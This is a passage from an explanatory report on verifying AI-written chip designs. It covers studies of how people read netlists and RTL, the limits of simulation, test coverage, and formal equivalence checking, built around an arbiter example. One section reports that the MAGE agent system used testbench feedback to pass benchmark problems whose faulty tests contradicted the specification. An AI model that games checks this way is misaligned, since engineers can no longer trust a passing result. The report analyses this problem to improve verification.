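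| Two outputs | 25–66% | 85–97% | 81–124 seconds |
| Three outputs | 23–36% | 56–77% | 153–210 seconds |
| Two outputs, one disguised gate | 19–34% | 78–79% | 123–170 seconds |

People took about seven to nine times as long on circuits with three outputs, which also have more gates, as on circuits with one. But the number of gates or outputs was a poor guide to difficulty. The four ordinary tasks with two outputs met the same design criteria, yet first-attempt success was 41 percentage points higher on the easiest than on the hardest. Becker and colleagues suspect that the layout, the number of connections and the types of gate explain the difference.

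People who did well on a test of mental processing speed tended to solve more tasks, but their scores were only weakly related to how fast they worked on the one task the researchers examined. A second group, with intermediate skills, showed much the same pattern as the novices on simple tasks, but did better on some complex tasks and worse on others.

Fourteen professionals also tried the game and discussed it in interviews. Most recognized their own methods in it, such as working backwards from an output to the inputs that control it. They said that real netlists can have millions of gates, and that they would normally write scripts to reduce the problem before reading by hand. ReverSim therefore covers only the last, manual stage of the work. It also leaves out flip-flops, so its results don't measure how well people follow a circuit's behaviour over time, which is the hard part of reading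 even the small arbiter.

In *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) studied what readers do during that manual stage by tracking the eye movements of 41 people at a university as they worked on six ReverSim tasks. Twenty of them talked through their thoughts while working, and the other 21 did so afterwards while watching a recording of their own eye movements. The tracker was accurate enough to show which gate a person was looking at, so the researchers could match comments made during a task to the gate in view at that moment. Comments made afterwards gave them more material.

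This study tested a method and did not set out to measure how well people understand circuits, but the method would suit a trial of the two arbiters. If an engineer added `hold` and broke the record of turns, the eye tracker would show whether they had looked at the logic that updates `last`, and their comments would show what they believed it did.

### What software leaves to the analyst

The students in the 2020 study used HAL, a free program for analysing netlists. Its developers know of no other publicly maintained tool for the purpose and no commercial equivalent (Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2025, *HAL*). HAL can identify which flip-flops together hold one number, and the order of its bits. It can also recognize additions and counters, and uses a solver to confirm that the gates compute them. The analyst sees the result as a graph, can unfold the logic in front of or behind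 any gate, and can simulate all or part of the circuit.

An example that comes with the program HAL shows what the analyst still has to do. The example is an encryption circuit that contains a Trojan. HAL locates the encryption logic, rebuilds its registers and draws the connections between them, including one from the register that holds the secret key to the output. HAL draws this connection like any other, so the analyst has to know that a key should never go to the output, then trace the gates to confirm the suspicion. Both steps require knowing what the registers are for.

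Few people have been trained to read circuits they did not design. Speith and colleagues have taught HAL to about 200 university students and more than 150 professionals. Companies and government agencies also train people but rarely talk about it, so the number of skilled analysts is unknown.

Karadağ and colleagues surveyed two decades of research on netlist analysis, which they divide into four steps: grouping the gates, identifying what each group does, recovering the algorithm the groups carry out together, and making sense of that algorithm in its context. Most published methods deal with the first two steps. For the last, they found only manual analysis by experts. No toolchain covers all four steps, partly because the methods make incompatible assumptions and need thresholds set by hand. Even if one did, experts would still have to interpret and validate its intermediate results.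 The literature search ended in December 2025, so the survey largely predates the AI agents that now read netlists. Those agents' explanations need to be tested separately.

Some of the obstacles in the survey do not affect a company that checks its own AI-written chip. Nearly all the methods are designed for an error-free netlist, which reverse engineers can seldom recover from a finished chip but which the company already has. Other obstacles may be worse for the company, because many methods group gates by looking for patterns common in conventional design, such as all bits of a number passing through similar logic, or gates having more connections inside their module than outside it. OpenAI's models may have weakened such patterns in the Jalapeño chip when they made operations share hardware. Researchers would have to run the methods on circuits like these to find out.

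### Reading RTL, and how long a million lines would take

RTL should be much easier to read than gates because it has names and modules, but there is even less evidence about how well people read it. No published controlled study appears to have measured how well engineers understand a complete RTL design that somebody else wrote.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Santiesteban, Huang and colleagues, reported in *CirFix*, a paper about a program that repairs faulty Verilog. They gave 41 students six short pieces of faulty code each, with a description of what the hardware should do, and asked them to find the faulty lines and suggest a correction. In some cases the program had highlighted lines it identified as possibly faulty, and the students preferred having the highlighting when a fault involved several lines. The experiment tested the highlighting, and the researchers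 left out faults for which the program marked more than 100 lines. Only six students reported two or more years of experience with hardware code. The results therefore cannot show how a professional would cope with a module of several thousand lines.

*Applying the Code Inspection Process to Hardware Descriptions* (Gilray, 1996) describes a year of formal inspections by professional engineers at one of Hewlett-Packard's chip divisions. The code's author usually gave an overview, then each inspector read the code alone, normally for two to four hours, before the team went through it together. Once, the team skipped the overview, and each reader took six to ten hours to read 900 lines of Verilog. Gilray believed that an hour with the code's author could have halved that time.

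These figures allow a rough estimate. Reading 900 lines in six to ten hours means 90 to 150 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need

1,000,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 6,700 hours to 1,000,000 ÷ 90 ≈ 11,100 hours

to read a million lines. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is roughly four to six years. If overviews halved the reading, it would still take 3,300 to 5,600 hours, plus about 1,100 hours for the overviews themselves. A single block of 10,000 lines, by contrast, would take 67 to 111 hours, or two to three weeks. Engineers could therefore read an important block in full, but hardly a whole chip.

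The estimate rests on one inspection thirty years ago, which Gilray mentions because it took unreasonably long. The estimate also ignores repeated blocks, which would shorten the reading. But it covers only a first reading by one person, and Hewlett-Packard used several readers for each piece of code. Fifty engineers could divide the million lines and finish within weeks or months, but none of them would have read the whole design, and they could all miss faults that arise between blocks.

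The inspections also found relatively few major defects, which Gilray attributes to the designers having already simulated and synthesized the code. About a third of the discussion concerned coding style, and nearly another third concerned how synthesis tools would handle the code. The main benefit was that designers learned good practice from one another. A team that must decide whether AI-written RTL is correct therefore has reason to run the tests first and to expect few bugs from the reading that follows.

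Hewlett-Packard's designers also had to begin each file with a header giving every signal's purpose, its reset value and any condition that always held. Such a header would have explained the arbiter's reset value. The headers and the author's overview gave readers the design intent that they could not get from the code. An AI agent can also write headers and give overviews, but if it has misunderstood its own design, the reader will start with the same misunderstanding.

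### Looking for the relevant part

Becker and colleagues note that people who study large netlists usually have a narrower goal than understanding the whole design, and Fyrbiak and colleagues likewise assume an analyst who may want to understand only parts of a design. Having a specific question saves time because the analyst can ignore the parts that aren't relevant to it.

For example, suppose an engineer reading the arbiter's netlist knows that output `n5` is client 0's grant and wants to know when it turns on. Gate `u7` produces `n5` from the request `n3` and the wire `n9`. Gate `u8` produces `n9` from the other request, `n4`, and the wire `n8`, which is the inverse of the flip-flop's output, `n7`. So client 0 gets its grant if it requests one and either client 1 is not requesting one or `n7` is on. The engineer has to read only three gates and a flip-flop, and can ignore the other five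 cells.

But four of those five cells help to update `n7`, and an engineer who has skipped them may add `hold` at `n5` and corrupt the record of turns. The partial reading answered the question correctly but left out what the engineer needed to know for the change. It would be safer to also trace `n7` back to what updates it, and the requests forward to whatever else uses them. In a large design, such searches can spread through much of the circuit, and the engineer has to decide where to stop.

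Selective reading works best for debugging, where a wrong output gives the reader a place to start, and least well for auditing. The auditor in HAL's example could concentrate on a few wires because everyone knows that a key must stay secret. An auditor with no particular fault in mind has no such way to narrow the search.

### From students to professional teams

The 2020 study shows that trained people can find and understand a small mechanism in a netlist of several thousand components within a working day. It does not show how often people in general would succeed, because Becker and colleagues chose the eight students, from 14 with complete data, for averaging above 95 percent on the training tasks. The expert's time was close to that of the fastest student, which suggests that the students were not too inexperienced for the task, but one expert's result cannot be generalized to the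 profession, and this expert already knew HAL.

The solution times cannot be used to estimate how fast people would read larger chips, because the students spent most of their time developing scripts that recognized one mechanism. The same scripts might search a netlist ten times as large with little extra human effort, whereas a small netlist with ten unfamiliar mechanisms could take weeks.

Professional teams usually have the RTL, a specification, a testbench and colleagues to ask, none of which the students had. But they have to deal with many blocks at once, often against a deadline, and without a paper that describes the mechanism they are looking for. They also have to pass on what they learn, whereas each participant in these experiments worked alone and never had to explain a circuit to a successor or return to it a year later. The nearest evidence on those tasks comes from experiments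 on maintaining AI-assisted software.

The findings on netlists also lack independent confirmation. Christof Paar, of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, is a co-author of the 2020 study, both ReverSim papers, the survey and the paper on HAL. The researchers acknowledge the limits of their samples and have produced almost all the available data, but another group using other tools and tasks might find that people read netlists differently. None of these experiments compared circuits written by people with circuits written by AI.

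## What simulation can show about a design nobody has read

Reading a million lines of RTL would take one engineer years, so engineers check most of a chip design by simulating it. A simulator computes what the circuit would do in each clock cycle for the inputs the testbench supplies. Engineers can simulate a design without knowing how it works, so simulation is the obvious way to check one that nobody has read.

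### How a testbench works

A testbench typically sends the same inputs to the design and to a reference model, then compares their outputs. For the arbiter, the reference model could be a few lines of Python that follow the three sentences of the specification. For VerCore, it was the simulator Spike.

Engineers write some simulation inputs by hand, for situations they know to be difficult. A program generates the rest at random, within rules that keep them valid, such as sending a processor only instructions that exist. Random inputs produce combinations that nobody thought of, but they can repeat easy cases millions of times. Engineers therefore measure coverage, which is how much of the design the tests have exercised.

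Code coverage is the share of the RTL that ran during the tests, which a tool measures automatically, for example in lines or branches. Coverage of planned behaviour is usually called functional coverage. Engineers use the specification to list the situations that the tests should produce, and the simulator records which ones occurred. *AI-Powered Hardware Verification*, by Sreekaladevi, Gadde and colleagues, describes a process in which each requirement leads to items in a verification specification, which then lead to coverage items. A final review can then check that the tests have addressed every requirement.

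The two measures can give different results even for the arbiter. Suppose a test resets it, lets client 0 request alone, and then lets client 1 request alone. Every line has run, so line coverage is 100 percent. But the clients never requested together, so the test would pass even if the arbiter granted both requests at once. A plan that listed "both request after client 0 had the last turn" would show that this case was untested. Code coverage also cannot reveal a function that the designer forgot, because a missing function has no lines to cover. The plan can reveal the omission only if somebody listed that function.

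### What a clean run proves

The arbiter has one bit of memory and three inputs besides the clock, so a testbench can try all 16 combinations. The result would be as good as a proof, but only for an engineer who knows that the circuit has just one flip-flop. A circuit with a few more could behave differently after some long sequence of requests, and the 16 tests might never show it.

Most circuits are too large to test exhaustively. Even an adder for two 32-bit numbers, which has no memory, has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. In a processor, the result also depends on what the registers and memories contain.

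Engineers can therefore test only a sample, and statistics limits what they can conclude from it. Suppose that each test independently has a probability *p* of failing. The chance that all *N* tests pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a billion clean cycles, the failure rate could still be as high as three per billion cycles. A chip running at 1 GHz goes through a billion cycles every second, so it could fail up to three times a second. To show that it fails less than once a year, engineers would need three years of running at full speed without a failure, and simulators are far slower than chips.

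The bound is an upper limit, so the chip may fail much less often. The design may even be perfect, but the clean run alone cannot show that. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and neither is usually true. Engineers choose rare and awkward inputs, which expose more bugs but make the 3/*N* bound inapplicable. Successive cycles also depend on each other. The load-wait fault in Itoh and Kadomoto's processor appeared at iteration 238, so a million separate runs of ten iterations would have missed it.

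The simulator can also be wrong. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) describes a program that generated unusual Verilog and compared how different simulators handled it. The program found 16 bugs, 15 of them previously unknown, in two open-source simulators and a commercial one. Some of the bugs produced plausible but incorrect results without warning. For example, Verilator corrupted the simulated state when a design wrote beyond the end of an array.

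### Designs that passed the tests but failed the proof

*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) reports that 44.2 percent of AI-generated designs that passed all the tests in a standard benchmark failed formal verification, a figure often used to show how much simulation misses. The figure comes from *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured it for a single model, GPT-4-Turbo.

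Jin and colleagues sampled 20 answers for each of the 50 small design tasks in the RTLLM v2 benchmark. They report that 51.3 percent of the answers passed the tests, but only 28.6 percent were mathematically proven equivalent to the benchmark's reference design. The difference of 22.7 percentage points amounts to 44.2 percent of the answers that passed the tests.

GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old. Equivalence with a reference design is also a stricter standard than correctness. If the description doesn't cover a situation, two designs can handle it differently and both be acceptable, but the equivalence proof will fail. The descriptions in RTLLM v2 average only 21 lines, so some of the 44.2 percent may have been reasonable answers.

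Better tests did not reliably close the gap. Jin and colleagues also built 60 harder tasks from real open-source designs, including a processor and an SD card controller. Their tests execute every line of each reference design, but may never run some lines of an AI-written answer.

| Model | Passed the tests | Passed the proof | Share of passing answers that failed the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 4.4% | 53% |
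| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 8.8% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 3% |
| o1-preview | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |

With the same tests, the share of passing designs that were wrong ranged from more than half to none. The zero was for o1-preview, which had one attempt per task and produced only eight passing designs. Still, the table shows that there is no single error rate for AI-written designs that pass their tests. Li and colleagues used a much newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, but did not measure this error rate for it. Some researchers now avoid the problem by scoring designs with a proof instead of tests, as in *NotSoTiny* (2025).

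### Faulty tests, and designs that fit them

Tests can also reject correct designs. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for faulty tasks in public RTL benchmarks, and engineers checked the results. They found roughly 5 to 10 percent of the tasks to be flawed. In one version of VerilogEval, a widely used set of 156 small tasks, every model they tried failed the same 21 tasks, 14 of which were flawed. Some VerilogEval tests required a register to start at a fixed value that the task description did not specify.

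Other teams found similar problems in a later version of VerilogEval. *EvolVE* (2026) reports inaccurate descriptions and inconsistent reference designs that often caused correct answers to fail. *Veri-Sure* (2026) describes a testbench written to connect to outputs `Y2` and `Y4` of a module whose outputs were `Y1` and `Y3`.

A faulty test is more dangerous when an AI system can keep changing its design until it passes. Li and colleagues audited 236 problems from three benchmarks and found 26 with defects that affected the pass-or-fail result. In nine of these, the testbench contradicted the written description, so a design could pass only by violating its requirements. MAGE, a system of several AI agents, used Gemini 4 Argon to pass one of the nine without access to the benchmark's testbench, and eight when it received feedback from the testbench.

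The same feedback raised MAGE's score on the 210 sound problems from 202 to 210, so it also helped the agents correct real mistakes. A passing result looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to compare the design's behaviour with the specification, or at least notice that the test contradicts the specification.

*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) proposes giving agents some tests for debugging and keeping others hidden for the final score, along with independent reference models and formal checks. A chip company could do the same. Hidden tests would catch a design that fits only the visible ones, but if both sets are based on the same wrong expectation, a wrong design will pass both.

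### Which errors reach the testbench

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), researchers at NVIDIA, sorted AI-written RTL errors by the stage at which they appear in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* They gave 17 models the 156 VerilogEval tasks, with ten attempts at each and no chance to use tools or correct mistakes. The classification has four types:

- *Syntactic* errors break the grammar of the language, such as a missing `end`.
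- *Semantic* errors obey the grammar but break other rules that tools check without running the design, such as two pieces of logic driving the same wire.
- *Solvable functional* errors appear only in simulation, on tasks that the model solved in at least one other attempt.
- *Unsolvable functional* errors appear in simulation on tasks that the model failed in all ten attempts.

Tools catch the first two types of error before simulation starts, and training a model on RTL mainly removes these errors. In one pair of models, the share of attempts with syntactic or semantic errors fell from 35.7 to 3.0 percent after such training, while the share with functional errors rose from 15.3 to 22.0 percent. The pass rate rose from 49 to 75 percent. But among attempts that compiled, about 23 percent were functionally wrong after training, compared with about 24 percent before, so clean compilation remained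 weak evidence that a design works.

All 17 models failed six tasks, but "unsolvable" may be the wrong word for them. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to complex reasoning over time or unusual specifications, yet one of the six simply asks for eight flip-flops. A flaw in the task is a more likely explanation, perhaps an unstated starting value like those Wang and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues describe the best model's pass rate of 90.8 percent as a ceiling, but newer models have exceeded it. In Li and colleagues' trial, Gemini 4 Argon solved 147 of 152 sound VerilogEval problems (97 percent) with one attempt at each.

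These types describe when an error appears, but not why the model made it. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) sorts 306 faulty designs by cause and separates a lack of RTL knowledge from a misunderstanding of the specification. Larger models and training on RTL reduced the errors caused by a lack of knowledge. A model that misunderstands the specification would probably make the same mistake in Python, which AI systems often use for reference models. If the same model writes both the design and the reference, they can give the same wrong answer.

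### Knowing which cases to try

Someone who has read a design knows where it is likely to break. Suppose an AI system writes an arbiter without the `last` bit. It counts clock cycles in a 16-bit counter, stores the count at each client's latest turn, and gives a tie to the client with the lower stored count. The design follows the specification until the counter passes 65,535 and starts again from 0. If client 1 then gets a turn, its stored count is lower than client 0's, so the arbiter treats client 1 as having waited longer and gives it the next tie too. If both clients keep requesting, client 0 gets no turns for about 65,000 cycles, and the display it feeds flickers.

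A random test of 10,000 cycles could execute every line, produce every planned kind of tie, and pass. The specification does not mention a counter, so a tester working only from it has no reason to run the test longer. An engineer who has seen the counter in the RTL would run the simulation past cycle 65,536, or start it with the counter near its maximum.

Real AI-written designs also contain faults that ordinary tests miss. Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models in *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows*. Some sequence detectors produced their output one clock cycle early, which simple tests could miss. Some traffic-light controllers had no rule for unused states, and the testbench never put them in one. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes, but a reader can spot either fault without guessing the right input.

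AI can also write the tests, and in far greater numbers than people can, but its testbenches are not yet reliable enough to accept unchecked. The 2026 survey *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* gives overall pass rates of 70 percent for the testbench generator CorrectBench and 72 percent for its successor ConfiBench, though newer models may do better. CorrectBench checks its own tests by generating several imperfect designs from the same specification. If most of them fail a test, CorrectBench treats the test as wrong and revises it.

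Researchers also judge testbenches by planting small faults in a correct design and counting how many the tests detect. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) lists this among the measures used for AutoBench, an earlier generator. It is a better measure than line coverage because a test must detect the wrong result as well as run the faulty line. Another approach is to show the AI which parts of a design its tests missed. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) reports that this substantially reduced the share of wrong designs among those that passed. This feedback would not help with the arbiter's counter, where coverage is already complete.

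The faults an AI's tests can catch also depend on what the AI is given. The test generator in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) is given only the specification, so it cannot copy a mistake from the RTL into the tests. But its random stress test lasts only 200 cycles for a circuit with memory, so no number of runs would reach the arbiter's fault at cycle 65,536. An AI system that read the RTL could find the counter, but it might also assume the design's behaviour is correct. A team could use both kinds of test writer, since they miss different faults.

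*Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes an AI system that compares a design's documentation with its RTL and writes assertions, which are precise statements about behaviour that a tool can test or prove. Of 167 assertions that reached formal verification, 71 qualified and 86 were false positives, meaning that they also failed on the reference design. Most of the false positives matched the documentation, which contradicted the reference RTL. According to its documentation, for example, one random-number generator acknowledged a request only after software had used all the random bits, but in the RTL it did so as soon as it had generated them.

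The system removed the false positives automatically because it had a trusted reference design. A new AI-written design usually has none, so an engineer would have to decide in each case whether the documentation or the RTL was wrong. Deciding is still much less work than finding the contradiction, and the engineer can judge a failed test from the specification and a recording of the signals, without having to trust the AI.

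A lack of failures is harder to interpret, since the AI may have overlooked the counter. An engineer can reduce this risk without reading all the logic by using software to list every register and its width, then checking that the test plan takes each counter past its maximum.

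## Proving that an AI rewrite behaves like a design people understand

Simulation tests a circuit only on the inputs that someone tries. Equivalence checking proves mathematically that two versions of a circuit give the same outputs for every allowed input sequence. Engineers who understand one version can therefore accept another that none of them has read, provided a tool proves that the two are equivalent.

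### Asking a solver for a difference

The usual method is to search for an input that makes the two circuits produce different outputs. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the combined circuit used for this search, called a miter. The tool feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results, so the miter's single output is 1 exactly when at least one pair of outputs differs.

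The tool then translates the miter into a logical formula for a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they give an input on which the circuits differ, and an engineer can replay it in a simulator. If the solver proves that none exist, the circuits agree on every input.

In the arbiter, for example, client 0's grant is `r0 & (~r1 | last)`. An AI system might rewrite this as `r0 & ~(r1 & ~last)`, and the solver would find no difference. If the system left out the second `~` and wrote `r0 & ~(r1 & last)`, the solver could return the case where all three signals are 1, in which the original grants the memory to client 0 and the rewrite does not.

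Proving two whole circuits equal in one step is often too hard, so tools split the proof into smaller ones by SAT sweeping. They simulate both circuits with random inputs to find internal wires that always match, then use a solver to try to prove each matching pair equal, working from the inputs towards the outputs. They merge each proven pair into a single wire, which makes the later proofs smaller. This works best when the circuits have many internal signals in common, so a rewrite that uses a different algorithm is harder to check than one that tidies up the original design.

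### Relating the stored values

A miter compares two circuits at a single moment. If both have the same registers, the tool can treat the stored values as extra inputs and their next values as extra outputs, and the method still works. But an AI system may also change what the registers hold. Suppose it replaces `last` with a register `turn` that always has the opposite value, and rewrites the logic to match:

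```
  assign g0 = r0 & ~(r1 & turn);
  assign g1 = r1 & (~r0 | turn);

  always_ff @(posedge clk)
    turn <= ~reset & (turn ? ~r1 : r0);
```

Here `turn` is 1 if client 1 will win the next tie. A tool that assumed `turn` and `last` were equal could set both to 1, let both clients request, and report that the original serves client 0 while the rewrite serves client 1. This would be a false alarm, because the two registers are never equal after a reset. To rule it out, the proof needs `turn = ~last` as an invariant, which is a condition that holds after reset and that every clock cycle preserves.

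With reset off, there are eight combinations of `r0`, `r1` and the stored bit:

| `r0` | `r1` | `last` | `turn` | `g0`, `g1` in the original | `g0`, `g1` in the rewrite | Next `last` | Next `turn` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
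| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The grants match in every row, and the next values of `last` and `turn` are again opposites. Reset sets `last` to 1 and `turn` to 0 whatever the clients request, so the invariant holds at the start. It therefore holds after every later clock cycle, and the two arbiters give the same grants in runs of any length. The registers could contain anything before the first reset, so the proof does not cover that period.

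The same method would expose the faulty arbiter that stores clock counts and fails when its 16-bit counter wraps around to 0. The natural invariant is that `last` is 1 exactly when client 1 has the higher stored count. A solver can start from any stored values, so it doesn't have to simulate 65,536 cycles first. It could start with the counter at 0 and stored counts of 65,535 for client 0 and 65,534 for client 1. If client 1 gets a turn, `last` becomes 1 but client 1's stored count drops to 0, which breaks the invariant. Somebody still has to confirm that the circuit can reach this starting point, which it can in this case.

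Tools find many invariants automatically. An AI system that has rewritten a circuit can also suggest one, and nobody has to trust the suggestion, because a wrong invariant only makes the proof fail. Similarly, in *RTLREX*, when a direct comparison of gates and RTL is inconclusive, an agent proposes which internal signals correspond to which RTL expressions. Separate checkers then prove the smaller claims, which together establish that the outputs match.

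### Why multiplication is hard

Before SAT solvers became the main method, tools often compared circuits using ordered binary decision diagrams. Each is a flow chart that tests the input bits in a fixed order and ends at 0 or 1, with all duplicate parts merged. For a given order, every function has exactly one diagram, so two circuits are equivalent if their diagrams are identical. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary-Decision Diagrams*, reports that an adder's diagrams grow only in proportion to the width of the numbers if the order alternates between the bits of the two numbers. For a multiplier, the diagrams for the middle bits of the product grow exponentially whatever the order.

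Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle bit of an *n*-bit multiplication needs at least 2^(*n*/8) nodes. That is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, so this bound alone did not rule out practical use. In 2005 Woelfel proved a lower bound of 2^(*n*/2)/61, which *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (Qin, 2026) describes as the best today. By this bound, the middle bit needs at least about 70 million nodes for 64-bit numbers and 3 × 10¹⁷ for 128-bit numbers, and the true sizes may be much larger.

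SAT solvers also struggle with multiplication. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, cites a test on multiplier comparisons from 2025 in which a modern solver did no better than one that was twenty years old. Liew also proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. The main type of SAT solver implicitly builds proofs by resolution, a rule that combines two logical clauses into a new one. For common multiplier circuits, any resolution proof that (*xy*)*z* equals *x*(*yz*) must have a length of at least

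2^Ω((*n*/log *n*)^(1/4)),

where Ω hides a constant factor. This grows faster than any power of *n*, so better search strategies cannot make the problem easy for these solvers at large widths. An AI system that regrouped a product of three numbers to shorten a slow path would create exactly this problem. Merely swapping two factors is different, since the known proofs grow only in proportion to about *n*⁶ log *n*. But they are still too long to be practical, and experiments suggest that solvers do not find them anyway.

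Today's tools therefore use other methods for arithmetic. For small circuits, they can simulate all input combinations in bulk. Chen and colleagues report that this exact simulation took four minutes to prove the middle outputs of two 16-bit multipliers equal, which SAT solvers could not do in 12 hours. The simulation's memory use doubles with every additional input bit, so it cannot handle a 64-bit multiplier, which has 128 input bits. Their program chooses between SAT solving and simulation for each pair of internal wires, and proved 23 more of 50 industrial arithmetic circuits than a leading open-source checker did.

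For large multipliers, the best tools use algebra. If 0 and 1 are ordinary numbers, "*x* and *y*" is the product *xy*, and "not *x*" is 1 − *x*. A circuit that adds two bits produces a carry *c* = *xy* and a sum bit *s* = *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. The carry counts double, so the result is

2*c* + *s* = 2*xy* + *x* + *y* − 2*xy* = *x* + *y*,

and the awkward product terms cancel. To check a multiplier, the tool starts with the output number minus the product of the two inputs. It replaces each signal with the polynomial for its gate, working back from the outputs. If everything cancels, the circuit multiplies correctly.

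Some fast adders at the end of a multiplier make the intermediate polynomials in an algebraic proof grow very large. One tool, AMulet2, replaces such an adder with a simple one, uses a SAT solver to prove that the two are equivalent, and does the algebra on the simpler circuit. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) used this method, and separately a second one, to prove all 192 designs in a benchmark of 64-bit multipliers correct. The proof assistant Lean checked each proof in under seven minutes. However, the 192 designs all combine known building blocks, and an AI system may produce a multiplier that doesn't fit these patterns.

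These proofs check the circuit against the equation "output = *a* × *b*", which anyone can read, so they need no reference circuit. People still have to trust the program that reads the circuit file, the list that records which wire carries which bit, and Lean's compiler. Earlier work checked the algebraic proof and the SAT proof separately. Kaufmann and Saccomani point out that both proofs could then be valid and the multiplier still wrong, if the proofs were about different circuits. They prevented this by having Lean read the circuit file and connect both proofs to it.

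### Moved registers and changed timing

Designers often speed up a circuit by retiming, which moves registers across logic so that each clock cycle has a similar amount of work. For example, two registers `a` and `b` may feed an AND gate. After retiming, the gate comes first and a single register `c` stores its result. The invariant between the two designs is `c = a & b`.

Checking such an invariant is coNP-complete, as is comparing two circuits without memory, according to *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026). The worst cases are therefore probably intractable, but solvers can handle many practical ones. Comparing two arbitrary circuits with memory is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Jiang and Brayton (2006) proved in *Retiming and Resynthesis* that the comparison remains this hard after repeated retiming and logic optimization if the history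 of the changes is lost. When a language model returns only a finished file, the checker doesn't have this history unless the rewriting tool logged each step.

This result is about the worst case, and many proofs are quick in practice. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), the system's two final proofs, which allow for changed registers, together took two seconds in a typical run and 251 seconds at most. Even so, these proofs limited the size of the designs the system could handle.

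Changing the number of pipeline stages raises a different problem, because it changes what "equivalent" should mean. *Sequential Equivalence Checking Beyond Clock Gating Verification* defines the term as producing the same output on every clock cycle, given the same inputs and valid starting states. The multiplier in OpenAI's Jalapeño chip that now finishes in one cycle instead of two would fail this test, even though its arithmetic is correct. Engineers can instead compare the results when each operation finishes, on whichever cycle that happens, but then they have to check that the surrounding logic works with the new timing.

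The engineers can also choose a definition that is too loose. Suppose an AI system makes the arbiter faster by storing the grants in registers, so that every grant appears one cycle later. If the definition allows a one-cycle delay, the proof succeeds. But the new arbiter is wrong, because the specification requires that a client get the memory immediately when no other client is requesting it.

### Decades of unread netlists

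Engineers have relied on synthesis for decades without reading the netlists it produces. As far as the circuit's function is concerned, they largely don't need to read AI-written RTL either, as long as a tool proves it equivalent to something they have read. A proof does not depend on who or what made the change, so it is as good for a language model's rewrite as for a synthesis tool's.

But engineers could leave netlists unread mainly because they kept the RTL. They changed the RTL and reran synthesis, so they rarely had to understand the gates. The exception is late changes made directly in the netlist, and in the `hold` example such a change broke the arbiter's record of turns. A company could treat AI rewrites like netlists, keeping the readable version as the master copy and repeating the rewrite and the proof after every change.

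Keeping a readable version as the reference for an AI rewrite takes more discipline than synthesis does. A synthesis tool applies programmed rules, whereas a language model may produce a different rewrite each time, and somebody has to measure the savings again. A team with a deadline may prefer to add a new function directly to the optimized version. The readable version then lacks that function and cannot serve as a reference for the whole design. The published accounts of AMD's AI-rewritten blocks do not mention which version its engineers now maintain.

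Ordinary synthesis also makes the proof easier than AI rewriting does. It usually leaves the registers in place, so the checker can pair them up and compare only the logic between them. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence Boosting the Design Confidence* explains that this method fails when logic moves across registers, and that working around the mismatches by hand is laborious. A language model can make such changes, and some of the savings in Jalapeño came from moving the boundaries between pipeline stages. Engineers had tools for this before AI. *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations*, by Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, describes IBM's need for checkers that could handle many kinds of register changes. But the long experience with unread netlists comes mostly from designs whose registers stayed in place.

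Synthesis tools also benefit from having many users, who report bugs that the toolmakers then fix. A single AI rewrite has not been tested by many users, and future synthesis tools may not be either. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) presents a method in which language models change both the RTL and the algorithms that synthesize it. When AI changes both, the equivalence checker becomes more important, and the same AI system should not be able to adjust it. So far, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, language models generally work alongside conventional checkers rather than replacing them.

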